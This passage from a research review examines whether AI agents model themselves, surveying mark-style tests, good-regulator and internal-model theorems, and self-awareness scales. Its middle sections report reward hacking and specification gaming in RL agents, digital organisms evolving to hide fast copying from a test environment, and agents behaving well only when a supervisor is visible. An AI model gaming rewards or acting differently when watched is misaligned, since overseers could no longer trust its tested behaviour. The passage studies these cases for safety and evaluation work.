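Moving the limit separates a reflex from the other two explanations only if the agent can discover the change. No agent can know about a silent change in advance, so the tester learns nothing from the first episode. The agent needs a memory that survives resets, or it must continue training. If it continues training, even a reflex will eventually shift, so the tester has to compare its speed of adjustment with that of an agent known to have only a reflex. The risk the agent takes near the limit must also not end the episode. Hopper's lunge would not work, because a fall at step 100 would end the episode before the agent could discover that it had another 50 steps.

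A tester could move a fault by making ramps pass through a different corner of the hide-and-seek arena. An agent that immediately tried every corner might be looking for simulator errors, or it might just have learned to explore corners. The tester could compare it with an agent trained to find hidden objects that move from corner to corner, to see how much searching an agent can learn from ordinary experience.

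The most useful of these tests is a new task that has the same reset rule but calls for a different final action. Suppose the agent has learned to jump at the end of a race. In the new task it collects fuel, which is worth nothing after the reset, so it should burn whatever is left near step 100. If it jumps instead, it has carried over a habit, but if it burns the fuel without practice, it probably represents the approaching end and how that will affect its rewards.

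Even this would show only that the agent represents a bounded run. Footballers also change tactics near the end of a match, which is not a simulation. To test whether the agent represents a run as artificial, the tester could first train it in red-bordered worlds, where resets erase losses and the physics has faults, and in green-bordered worlds, where losses persist and the physics is sound. The agent then learns that resets also erase losses in blue-bordered worlds, but meets no faults there. If it now looks for faults more in blue worlds than in green ones, it has grouped resets and faults as signs of one kind of situation. This is still a regularity, though a much more general one, and an agent without language may have no other way to represent that a run is artificial.

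### What the recorded cases support

The best direct evidence on *Q\*bert* suggests that the agent exploited the fault by reflex. The researchers ran the same network 30 times, changing only how many steps, up to 30, the agent spent doing nothing at the start. It scored poorly in 22 runs. An agent that had learned how the fault worked should have reproduced it more reliably, unless the fault could not be triggered from most of those starts.

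*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical guide, treats simulator bugs as a routine problem and suggests checking whether a scripted policy can reproduce the impossible behaviour. The same check is useful here. If a fixed list of button presses produces the exploit, the exploit does not require a self-model and is not evidence for one, though the agent might still have one.

Skilful exploitation may only reflect better search. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) drew on about 60 cases and blamed badly specified tasks rather than flaws in the learning algorithms. Krakovna and colleagues expect stronger algorithms to find more intricate loopholes. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) studied 15,247 training episodes in 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated robots. How often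 agents exploited their rewards depended significantly on how frequent the rewards were and how well they matched the real goal. This is consistent with reward shaping the exploits directly, but an agent that represented its training would also respond to its rewards.

The case that looks most like awareness of a test involves digital organisms, small self-copying programs that are far too simple for such awareness to be plausible. Charles Ofria, who studied these organisms, wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy faster. After every mutation, his system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and eliminated the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then rose. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those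 inputs.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. The organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could still copy faster than its parent. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each family line in the normal environment.

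Selection explains all of this. The test removed fast copiers that revealed their speed, so the remaining fast copiers were those that happened to stop or be slow during the test. No organism had to represent the test or the consequences of failing it. This complicates Byrnes's argument that a system without information about its own operations has no basis for deception. Such a system may be unable to plan a deception, but selection can still produce behaviour that hides an ability from a tester.

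The same problem could arise with a supervisor. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes an "absent supervisor" problem among its simple environments and scores agents with a measure they cannot see. An agent that behaves well only when a supervisor is present may have learned what one visible sign predicts. A tester can check whether the good behaviour depends on that sign alone by changing the sign while leaving the supervision in place.

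Some agents with language write that they are probably in a test, but their training text describes tests. For agents without language, reflexes and learned regularities can explain the recorded exploits, and none requires the agent to represent that it is in training. The exploits are also poor evidence that the agents lack such a representation, because the published accounts do not report giving them a new task with the same reset rule. A designer would have to run that test to check that the chip placer lacks this self-model, but if the aim is only to stop it from exploiting its wire estimate, measuring the real wires on a sample of its layouts would be better.

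## Theorems that a good controller must contain a model

Behavioural tests and probes can both miss a self-model. If a mathematical proof showed that a certain task requires a self-model, a designer could infer one from good performance without relying on either. The proof could not be used to certify that a restricted system has no self-model, because a system that does the task badly, or never attempts it, might still have one. Several theorems connect good control with having a model, but they mostly concern a model of the thing controlled, and it is not obvious whether any of them requires a model of the controller.

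### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970) gave their paper a title that states its claim, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. In their setup, a system is in some state s, a regulator takes an action r, and the two together determine an outcome z. Regulation is better the less the outcome varies, which they measured by its entropy,

H = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

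This is zero if the outcome is always the same. Suppose cold, mild and hot days are equally common, and a heater has three settings.

| Weather | Heater high | Heater low | Heater off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20 °C | 15 °C | 10 °C |
| Mild | 25 °C | 20 °C | 15 °C |
| Hot | 30 °C | 25 °C | 20 °C |

A regulator that always chooses "low" produces three equally likely temperatures, so the entropy is about 1.58 bits. One that chooses "high" on cold days, "low" on mild days and "off" on hot days always produces 20 °C, so the entropy is zero. If the room had a second, equally good heater, the regulator could pick between the two at random and still produce 20 °C, but this would be needlessly complicated. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators choose their action as a fixed function of the system's state, r = h(s). They called such a regulator a model of the system.

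That is much less than the title claims. The proof covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex", as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They credit the mathematician John Baez and John Wentworth with noticing, in earlier blog posts, that the original paper does not prove its title. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that h may assign the same action to every state. If good insulation keeps a room at 20 °C in any weather, the simplest best regulator leaves the heater off all year, and it counts as a model of the weather even though it contains no information about the weather.

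*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* quotes Wentworth's view that the original paper might have the most misleading title and summary of any mathematics paper he knew. His own post, *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), replaces minimum entropy with maximum expected utility and allows for imperfect knowledge. The first change matters because a room that is always at 35 °C has zero entropy, even if that is too hot. Some researchers still accept the original title's claim. For example, *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) summarises the theorem as showing that every good regulator must contain a good approximation of the system.

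### Cancelling a disturbance

The internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976, is a more precise result from control engineering. It concerns controllers that bring the error to zero and keep it there, even if the machine differs slightly from its specification.

To see why this can take a model, suppose a draught cools a room by d degrees and a heater warms it by u, leaving the room e = d − u degrees below its target. A simple controller sets the heating in proportion to the error, say u = 2e. It settles where e = d − 2e, or e = d/3, so a draught of 6 degrees leaves the room 2 degrees too cold. It can never hold the error at zero, because with no error it would turn the heating off.

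An integrator adds up past errors instead:

uₜ₊₁ = uₜ + 0.5eₜ.

The heating starts at zero and rises to 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on towards 6, while the error halves at every step. Once the error is zero, the rule reduces to uₜ₊₁ = uₜ and the heating stays at 6. The draught follows the same rule, dₜ₊₁ = dₜ. The controller therefore contains a copy of the process that generates the disturbance, though it must estimate the draught's strength from its errors.

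Now suppose the draught varies as a sine wave that repeats every six steps: 0, 5, 5, 0, −5, −5 (the negative values are warm air). Each value equals the previous one minus the one before that. In general, a sine wave that advances by an angle ω at each step obeys

dₜ₊₁ = 2cos(ω)dₜ − dₜ₋₁,

and 2cos(ω) is 1 for a six-step cycle. To keep the error at zero, the controller has to go on producing this sequence while its input tells it nothing. It needs an oscillator of the same frequency, uₜ₊₁ = uₜ − uₜ₋₁ plus a correction for any error. An oscillator with an eight-step cycle would drift out of time, and an integrator would hold a constant value while the draught changed.

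Wonham (2018) describes how engineers generalised the constant signal in ordinary industrial controllers to signals from any linear outside system. The usual summary is that a feedback regulator must incorporate a dynamic model of its environment. *The Internal Model Principle*, an online explanation, says that every word of this summary needs qualification. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) notes that the classical proof applies to linear systems whose laws do not change over time. Engineers have extended it to many nonlinear systems, but only under further conditions.

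### What counts as a model of the disturbance

Hepburn and Wonham's more abstract version of the principle does not require linearity. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) set out its assumptions in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*.

1. There is an environment that nothing else influences, a "plant" (the machine or room to be controlled), and a controller that can observe the plant's full state.
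2. From any starting point, the whole system eventually reaches its target states and stays there.
3. Once it is there, the controller no longer needs its input.
4. From then on, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system.

Given these assumptions, the controller's states follow those of the environment, possibly with less detail. In the six-step example, the last two heating values identify which step of the cycle the draught has reached.

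Baltieri and colleagues find the fourth assumption hard to justify, and the third excludes many ordinary controllers. For example, a controller that keeps a room within a range of temperatures despite random gusts has to keep reacting. A proof that relies on the third assumption cannot show that such a controller contains a model.

Baltieri and colleagues' Bayesian interpretation reverses the relationship. For each state of the controller, an observer collects all the states of the modelled system that can occur with it and treats this set as the controller's belief. They prove that these beliefs change like those of a Bayesian reasoner that tracks which states are possible but not how probable they are. Oddly, this reasoner never learns anything from its observations, which follows from the third assumption.

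Ruffini drops the requirement of a copy altogether. He counts a regulator R as good if it makes the output of the world W more compressible, meaning that a shorter computer program can reproduce it. Let Δ be the number of bits saved, and M the number of bits that W and R share, so that knowing one shortens the description of the other by M. The probability of any particular pair, given the observed output, is then at most

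C × 2^(M − Δ),

where C is a constant. Each bit by which M falls short of Δ halves this limit, so a regulator that saves a great deal probably shares a great deal of information with the world. The theorem does not identify that information. Nor can anyone calculate the quantities exactly, because no program can find the length of the shortest program for every output.

### A thermostat with beliefs

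Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that covers every good regulator in their framework, including agents that cannot observe their whole environment. They describe the agent and its environment as two systems that change in discrete steps without randomness. An observer chooses a "good set", the combinations of agent state x and environment state y that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty subset R that the two systems never leave once they are in it.

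For example, a thermostat might have to keep a room between 19 and 25 °C. The temperature rises by one degree per step with the heating on and falls by one degree with it off. Its sensor reports only "cold" (20 or below), "hot" (24 or above) or "neither". The thermostat turns the heating on when it receives "cold", off when it receives "hot", and otherwise changes nothing. R can then consist of "on" with 20 to 23 °C and "off" with 21 to 24 °C.

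The observer now interprets each state of the thermostat as a belief, the set of temperatures that go with it in R:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}.

When the heating is on, the thermostat "believes" that the room is between 20 and 23 °C, which implies that it will be between 21 and 24 °C one step later. If the sensor then reports "neither", 24 is ruled out, and the remaining temperatures all fit the belief for "on". If it reports "hot", the temperature must be 24, which fits the belief for "off". A careful reasoner would remember the exact temperature, but Virgo and colleagues allow the agent to forget it. They prove that an observer can always construct such beliefs for a good regulator, and that according to those beliefs the goal is always met.

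The model may be trivial. A doorstop holding a door open has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that an engineer should always begin by building a model. They also emphasise that the observer chooses the boundary of the agent, its goal and the collection R, so the model depends as much on the observer as on the agent. The theorem cannot be used to identify which systems contain a self-model, because even a doorstop has beliefs under it.

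### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues obtain a much more informative result by requiring the agent to perform well on many goals. Their theorem concerns a transition model, which gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. The theorem applies when the environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and at least two actions. The transition probabilities must not change over time, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent receives a goal as an input and always chooses the same action given the same history and goal.

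A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between sequences. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues prove that its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

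√[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The table gives this limit for a transition with a true probability of 0.3.

| Goal depth | Succeeds at least 90% as often as the best agent | Succeeds at least 10% as often |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

A hundredfold increase in depth cuts the error limit to a tenth. An agent that does at least a tenth as well as possible must therefore encode fairly accurate probabilities, even if it usually fails at very long goals. For agents close to the best, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

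The proof includes a procedure for extracting the estimates. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens 30% of the time. The tester offers it a choice of two goals, each involving ten pushes. If the robot first presses a red button, the door must then open at most k times. If it first presses a green button, the door must open more than k times. The tester needs to see only which button the robot presses. With k = 2, the red goal has a 38% chance of success, so green is the better choice. With k = 3, the red goal has a 65% chance, so red is better. The tester raises k until the robot switches from green to red, then subtracts a half from k and divides by the number of pushes, which gives 2.5 ÷ 10 = 0.25. With 100 pushes, a perfect robot would switch at k = 30, and the estimate would be 0.295.

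Agents that pursue only immediate results need not contain a model. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. If every action has the same effect, all choices are equally good, whether the chance of success is 1% or 99%. Richens and colleagues use this case to prove that the policy of a perfect short-sighted agent puts no limits on the transition probabilities.

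The researchers tested a simplified procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. With goals of depth 100, the average error fell from 0.156 for agents that had learned from 500 random steps to 0.032 for those that had learned from 10,000. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions, but the procedure still worked well. However, the researchers had designed these agents to plan with an explicit learned model. The experiment therefore tests whether the procedure can recover a model from behaviour, not whether an agent without such a component forms one.

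Richens and colleagues note that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous list of the right first action for every goal would also satisfy the theorem. Few of the agents in earlier sections meet its conditions. The chip placer has a single goal and cannot take a macro off the canvas, so it cannot return to an earlier state within an episode. The Sokoban agent can make a puzzle unsolvable with one bad push.

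### Whether the model has to include the controller

| Result | What the model covers | Must it include the controller? |
|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | The system's state, possibly in no detail | No |
| Internal model principle | The source of the disturbance | No |
| Baltieri and colleagues, without the fourth assumption | The whole system | Yes, but trivially |
| Ruffini | Unspecified information about the world | No |
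| Virgo and colleagues | The environment, as an observer defines it | No |
| Richens and colleagues | The effects of actions on the state | Only its effects, and any part of it that the state records |

The single positive result is that Baltieri and colleagues' first three assumptions are enough for the controller to model the full system, meaning the environment, the plant and the controller itself. This is less interesting than it looks because a model here is only a match between states, and a controller's state always matches itself. For example, when a heater's switch is on, its position correctly indicates that it is on but reveals nothing about the rule that moves it.

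The theorem of Virgo and colleagues also applies to an organism that regulates its own temperature, but the model they attribute to the organism is still a model of its environment. Whether such a model can cover parts of the body depends on where the observer draws the boundary between agent and environment. If the agent is a robot's computer, the robot's arm is part of the environment, so beliefs about the environment include beliefs about the arm. This is no longer true if the observer treats the whole robot as the agent.

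The same applies to the transition model. Suppose a robot's observed state includes its joint angles and gripper position. If the robot meets the conditions of Richens and colleagues, it must encode how its commands move the gripper, which is the information in a body model. It must also encode which changes depend on its actions. If the state is an overhead map with several figures, this includes which figure responds to its commands, provided that the figure is always the same one. If the agent controls a different figure in each game, the state no longer contains all the relevant information, so the theorem does not apply.

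The theorem therefore covers the body, effects and location, but only in the sense that information about them is present. It does not cover confidence or the training situation. The expression P(s′ | s, a) describes what happens if the agent takes action a, not which action it will take, how often its judgement is wrong, what hardware it runs on or how it was trained.

### When an agent might need to describe itself

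None of these theorems shows that an agent must represent its own policy or reliability. In some situations it would seem to need to, but what follows is an argument, not a proof.

One is a choice whose outcome depends on the agent's future competence. A robot can cross a narrow ledge or take a longer route. With perfect steering it would cross the ledge 95% of the time, but its own steering is unsteady and it would succeed only 60% of the time. The longer route works 80% of the time for any robot. Many planners calculate the value of a state as

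V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

which assumes that the agent will make the best choice at every later step. A robot that planned this way would choose the ledge and do worse than it could have done. To get the right answer, it has to replace the maximum with an average over the actions it will really take, Σₐ π(a | s) Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′). The new term, π, is a description of its own policy. A guarantee of good performance could even force the choice. A robot that must succeed at least 80% as often as the best agent cannot take the ledge, since 0.60 ÷ 0.95 is only 63%, while the longer route gives 84%.

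Damage raises a similar problem. If a motor may fail without any sensor reporting it, the effect of a command depends on something the robot cannot sense and has to infer from the results of its commands. The closest theorem is an earlier one by Richens and Everitt (2024), which Richens and colleagues summarise. It shows that an agent able to adapt to a sufficiently large set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. A failed motor could be one of those changes, but the theorem does not require the agent to represent the motor as part of itself.

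Copies are the most unusual case. Two identical robots meet at a doorway and cannot communicate. A robot that goes through alone gains 1, each loses 1 if both go, and a robot that waits gets nothing. If both go with probability q, each can expect

q(1 − q) − q² = q − 2q²,

which is highest at q = 1/4. Now suppose one robot has a perfect record of its copy going a quarter of the time, and treats this as a fixed fact about the environment. Going then appears to be worth 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so it decides always to go. Its copy reasons identically and they collide. To avoid this, the robot has to take into account that the other robot's policy will change along with its own.

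Training can weaken all three arguments. A robot that has crossed the ledge hundreds of times can learn that crossing is worth 60% without separately estimating its steering. It can learn to walk with a broken motor by adjusting its policy directly. A training program that scores both copies together can settle on q = 1/4 even though neither robot represents the other as a copy. Self-description seems necessary only when the relevant fact about the agent varies, the agent cannot observe it directly, and the agent has to allow for it in tasks it has not practised. A future theorem would probably have to include all these conditions, and would also have to exclude the enormous list of correct responses.

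A tester looking for such self-knowledge would have to change the door procedure, because a robot choosing between crossing the ledge at most k times and more than k times can always fail on purpose. The tester could offer the ledge or a gate that opens with a known probability, and raise that probability until the robot prefers the gate. A robot that switches near 60% is allowing for its unsteady steering, while one that waits until about 95% is planning as though it steered perfectly. Switching near 60% could still be a habit from training, so the tester could make the steering worse, let the robot discover this during another task, and see whether it then switches at a lower probability.

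## Scales of self-awareness applied to machines

Each test or theorem discussed so far concerns one or two aspects of a self-model. Psychologists and engineers have also devised scales that rank several abilities, so that one number can describe a child, an animal or a machine. The number is informative only if anything that has a higher ability also has the lower ones.

### Levels in children and kinds of self-knowledge

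Researchers who work on artificial selves often borrow a scale from child development. *Five levels of self-awareness as they unfold early in life* (Rochat, 2003) describes five levels above a zero level.

| Level | What it requires | Evidence and typical age |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Confusion | Nothing; the reflection seems part of the surroundings | Adults too, when their own reflection startles them |
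| 1. Differentiation | Telling one's own movements and touch from other events | From birth, babies turn towards a stranger's finger on the cheek more than towards their own hand |
| 2. Situation | Relating one's body to the things around it | From 2 months; at 4–6 months, babies reach less when weights on their wrists make them likelier to topple |
| 3. Identification | Treating the reflection as standing for one's own body | At 18 months, children reach for a mark on their face |
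| 4. Permanence | Recognising oneself in old pictures and films | 3–4 years |
| 5. Self-consciousness | Imagining how one appears to other people | 4–5 years |

The fourth level helps explain why three-year-olds struggle with delayed video. One girl of that age correctly named herself in a video, then asked why the child on the screen was wearing her shirt.

Rochat compares the levels to the layers of an onion, each added to the last. Even in children the order is not strict. Many two-year-olds are embarrassed at a mirror, and he interprets this as an early sign that they are thinking about how others see them. Yet they do not reach the fourth level until a year or two later. He admits that how this embarrassment relates to the fifth level is largely a mystery.

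In 1988, the psychologist Ulric Neisser distinguished five kinds of self-knowledge without ranking them. The ecological self is the body as a person perceives it in its immediate surroundings, and the interpersonal self comes from emotional exchanges with others. The extended self depends on memory and anticipation. The private self appears when a child discovers that nobody else has its experiences, and the conceptual self consists of a person's beliefs about what they are. *The ecological self in historical context* (Neisser, 2010) connects the first kind with research on how people experience their bodies. Each kind draws on different information, so one can develop late or fail while the others work normally.

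### Levels in engineering

Peter Lewis and other computer engineers turned Neisser's kinds of self-knowledge into levels of computational self-awareness. A server that shares work with other servers can illustrate these levels.

1. Stimulus-awareness: it registers the requests that arrive.
2. Interaction-awareness: it has learned that passing work to a neighbour slows the neighbour down.
3. Time-awareness: it remembers past traffic and predicts the evening peak.
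4. Goal-awareness: it represents its own targets, and can trade speed against electricity.
5. Meta-self-awareness: it monitors how well the other levels work, and stops forecasting when forecasts cost more than they save.

The first level needs no self-model, because a request is not information about the server. The fifth level is closer to metacognition than to Rochat's fifth level, because the server does not need to represent how others see it.

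Li and colleagues describe a different engineering scale from aviation, Mica Endsley's three levels of situational awareness, in which a pilot perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean, and projects what will happen next. In *Awareness in robotics* (2024), Della Santina, Hernandez Corbato and colleagues introduce eight European projects on artificial awareness and write that there is no common framework for comparing levels across domains. One of the projects uses "awareness" and "artificial consciousness" almost interchangeably, while another uses "awareness" to mean a vehicle's estimates of its state, other agents' intentions, uncertainty and risk.

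### A sharp divide or a gradual one

Gallup thinks self-recognition sharply divides humans and great apes from monkeys. His main evidence is that monkeys still fail the mark test after months with a mirror. According to Nautilus, he argues that the divide matters because an animal must be aware of itself before it can consider what others know or want, and he points out that people with schizophrenia often have trouble with both. Povinelli dismisses this reasoning as "folk psychology". The schizophrenia example is weak because one illness can impair two abilities that do not depend on each other.

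De Waal replies in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* that evolution builds complex abilities in small steps, so closely related species should not differ completely. He also thinks every animal needs some concept of self, since a monkey, for example, has to judge whether a branch will carry its weight before it jumps. Animals that fail the mark test don't all treat the reflection as a stranger. From the first time they saw a mirror, female capuchin monkeys made eye contact with their reflection about 38 times as often as with an unfamiliar monkey, and males about 11 times as often.

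De Waal's scale therefore has no zero level, although it still places apes above monkeys. Rochat gives monkeys that endlessly threaten their reflection as an example of level 0, but the capuchins do not fit this description.

Species can differ sharply in test results without differing as sharply in ability. Suppose passing the mark test takes three independent steps. If members of one species have a 50% chance of completing each step and members of another have a 90% chance, their pass rates are 12.5% and about 73%. Gallup could therefore be right that the mark test divides species sharply, while de Waal is right that the abilities behind it vary by degree.

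### A robot that describes itself

*Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model–Driven Robots* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to apply such a scale to a machine. The researchers connected Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model that also accepts images, to a wheeled robot about half a metre long. The model received camera pictures, the distance to the nearest obstacle in eight directions, and the robot's position, orientation, speed and acceleration. The instructions avoided robotic terms, for example by calling the sensors "sources of information". Given each set of readings and a summary of its earlier answers, the model had to state what it was, how big it was, how it moved and what was around it. A second copy of Gemini scored the answers from 0 to 5.

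| Dimension | Average score | What the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 3.27 | At first a "static sensing unit", later a mobile indoor robot |
| Size | 3.14 | Length, height and width each wrong by 41–56% |
| Movement | 3.37 | Plausible descriptions after about 100 rounds |
| Surroundings | 2.59 | Coherent descriptions of the scene, with no improvement over time |

The researchers then removed one input at a time. Without the camera, the identity score fell to 1.66, and the model often described itself as an inspection drone holding a fixed position. Without the summary of earlier answers, the scores swung between 0 and 5. Removing any other single sensor made little difference, probably because the remaining ones supplied similar information.

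The size estimates were marked leniently. An estimate that is wrong by half can earn more than 3 out of 5 because the scoring rewards plausibility, and the model can give a plausible size for an indoor robot without measuring this one. The same objection applies when the model identifies itself as a robot. Gemini's training data included a great deal about robots, and a device that reports wheel-like movement and distances to obstacles in a gymnasium is probably a robot. A person could reach that conclusion from somebody else's recordings. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues partly concede this. Their statistical analysis suggested that the model's judgment of what it was influenced its description of how it moved, rather than the reverse, which they attribute to its knowledge from training.

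More fundamentally, the language model did not drive the robot. A separate mapping program chose the route, so the model had no commands of its own to compare with the sensor readings. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the system clearly reaches Rochat's first two levels through sensorimotor contingencies. They credit it with only part of the third because it did not name the robot's exact make and model. This is a stricter requirement than the mirror test's, since a child can reach for a sticker on their own forehead without knowing what species they belong to.

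The amount of data is also unclear. The paper reports 657 observations from three and a half minutes of driving, but elsewhere it gives a rate of one reading per second, which would yield 210.

A simple control would give the model recordings from a different robot with the same instructions. The model would probably describe that robot as itself. A fairer test of differentiation would have the model steer one of two identical robots while receiving readings from both, and work out which readings followed from its commands.

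### Four systems on Rochat's scale

Rochat wrote about children, so placing other systems on his scale means inferring a level from experiments that had other purposes.

| System | Level | Reason | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with a learned body model | 2 | It plans movements around obstacles from an estimate of where its body is | Yes; engineers often pick out its body for it, so it may lack level 1 |
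| Standard Atari agent | 0 | It can score well without separating what it controls from what else moves | Yes; training may produce this distinction without anyone noticing |
| Planning agent with a learned simulator | 1 | Its predictions differ according to the action it considers | Yes; it may represent the figure it moves only as a tool |
| Cleaner wrasse | 3 | It scrapes its throat after seeing a mark there in a mirror | Yes; de Waal places it with monkeys |

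The disagreement over the wrasse is partly about words. In The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Certain fish species might be more self aware than we believed* (2019), Jordan, a researcher on the fish experiments, says that the fish come to recognise the reflection as a representation of their own bodies but are not self-aware. Rochat's definition counts that recognition as level 3 self-awareness. De Waal raises a more substantial doubt, that the fish may need to feel the mark as well as see it.

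The wrasse attacks pictures of its own face less than pictures of strangers, which might even suggest level 4. But babies of five or six months can also tell video of themselves from video of another baby, and Rochat attributes this to familiarity with their own features, which they need not understand as theirs.

### Higher abilities without lower ones

A strict scale of self-awareness can be tested by checking which combinations of abilities occur. Five abilities that a system either has or lacks allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations, but only six are possible if each ability requires all the earlier ones. Children mostly fit this pattern because one body and one set of senses produce all the abilities, and the early ones provide experience from which the later ones develop. Machines may not fit it, because engineers can build a later ability directly without the earlier ones.

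A machine can show behaviour from a higher level of the scale without the abilities of a lower one. The small humanoid that reached for a sticky note on its face behaved as expected at level 3, but its program never checked whether the image moved with it, which is the basis of level 1. A warehouse robot could find itself in last year's security footage by reading its serial number, as level 4 seems to require, without being able to tell its own movements from another robot's. A chatbot can discuss at length how people see it, although it has no body to locate in its surroundings.

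A defender of the scale can answer that these machines only imitate the higher levels. On this view, the humanoid did not identify itself, because identification includes the earlier abilities. This keeps the levels in order by making the order part of the definition. But a tester then cannot infer the lower abilities from a pass at level 3 and has to test each one separately, which the ranking was supposed to make unnecessary.

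Rochat's scale also leaves out confidence and the training situation, two of the five aspects of a self-model. A chip placer that accurately predicted its own failures, or represented that it was in training, could still be at level 0.

Li and colleagues rate several kinds of subject on four separate dimensions, although they give no scoring rule.

| Dimension | Dolphins | Human infants | Autonomous vehicles | Social robots | Language-model chatbots |
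|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognition | Low | No | No | No | High |
| Self-awareness | Low | Low | No | Low | Low |
| Social awareness | Low | Low | No | High | Low |
| Situational awareness | High | Low | High | Low to high | High |

Chatbots are hard to place on any scale of ordered levels. Li and colleagues describe self-awareness as providing the information that metacognition needs, yet they rate chatbots high on metacognition and low on self-awareness. Their "no" for self-awareness in vehicles also reflects a demanding definition, since a car that judges whether it will fit into a parking space uses a model of its own body.

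A ranking based on the sum of the ratings depends on how each rating is weighted. If "no" counts as 0, "low" as 1 and "high" as 2, infants score 3 and autonomous vehicles 2 with equal weights. If situational awareness counts three times as much as each of the other ratings, the vehicles score 6 and infants 5.

### Profiles instead of ranks

In January 2026, Meertens and colleagues proposed describing each system by a profile of its awareness. Their provisional dimensions are spatial, temporal, metacognitive and agentive awareness, plus self-awareness in the limited sense of a system monitoring its own physical state. Agentive awareness concerns which actions are possible and how to adjust them. For each dimension, an evaluator chooses abilities that matter for the system's work, such as detecting a fault in its own body, and tests each with several tasks. The tasks can differ between a drone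 and a surgical robot as long as they test the same ability. The evaluator also measures how consistently the system succeeds, how well it copes with disturbances and whether it can handle new conditions. A thermostat does not count as aware because it cannot adapt its one response or combine temperature with other information.

The proposal specifies no tasks or scores, and its example profiles of a delivery swarm, a farm gripper and a medical image classifier are hypothetical. Its dimensions also omit the training situation, though an evaluator could add it.

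Meertens and colleagues cite a robot swarm experiment that shows why a higher rank need not mean a better system. The robots had either rough or exact information about where boxes were, and could either only detect their own faults or also diagnose them. The swarm at the top of the scale, with the most information of both kinds, was not the most efficient.

Ranks still have advantages. A rule that applies from level 3 upwards is easier for a regulator to explain and enforce than one that refers to a five-sided chart. Profiles also often don't show which of two systems is more self-aware, because one profile clearly exceeds another only if it is at least as high on every dimension. If two systems never tie and each is equally likely to lead on any of five independent dimensions, the chance that one leads on all five is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. Real abilities tend to go together, so the true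 figure is probably higher, but many comparisons would still require deciding which dimensions matter most.

That decision depends on the purpose of the comparison, and assigning a single rank settles it in advance for every purpose. A regulator can keep the convenience of levels by setting a separate threshold on each relevant dimension. A rule for delivery robots might require them to detect damage to their own bodies. For a restricted system such as the chip placer, the rule might require further investigation at any sign that the system represents its own training, even if it ranks at the bottom of every scale designed for children.
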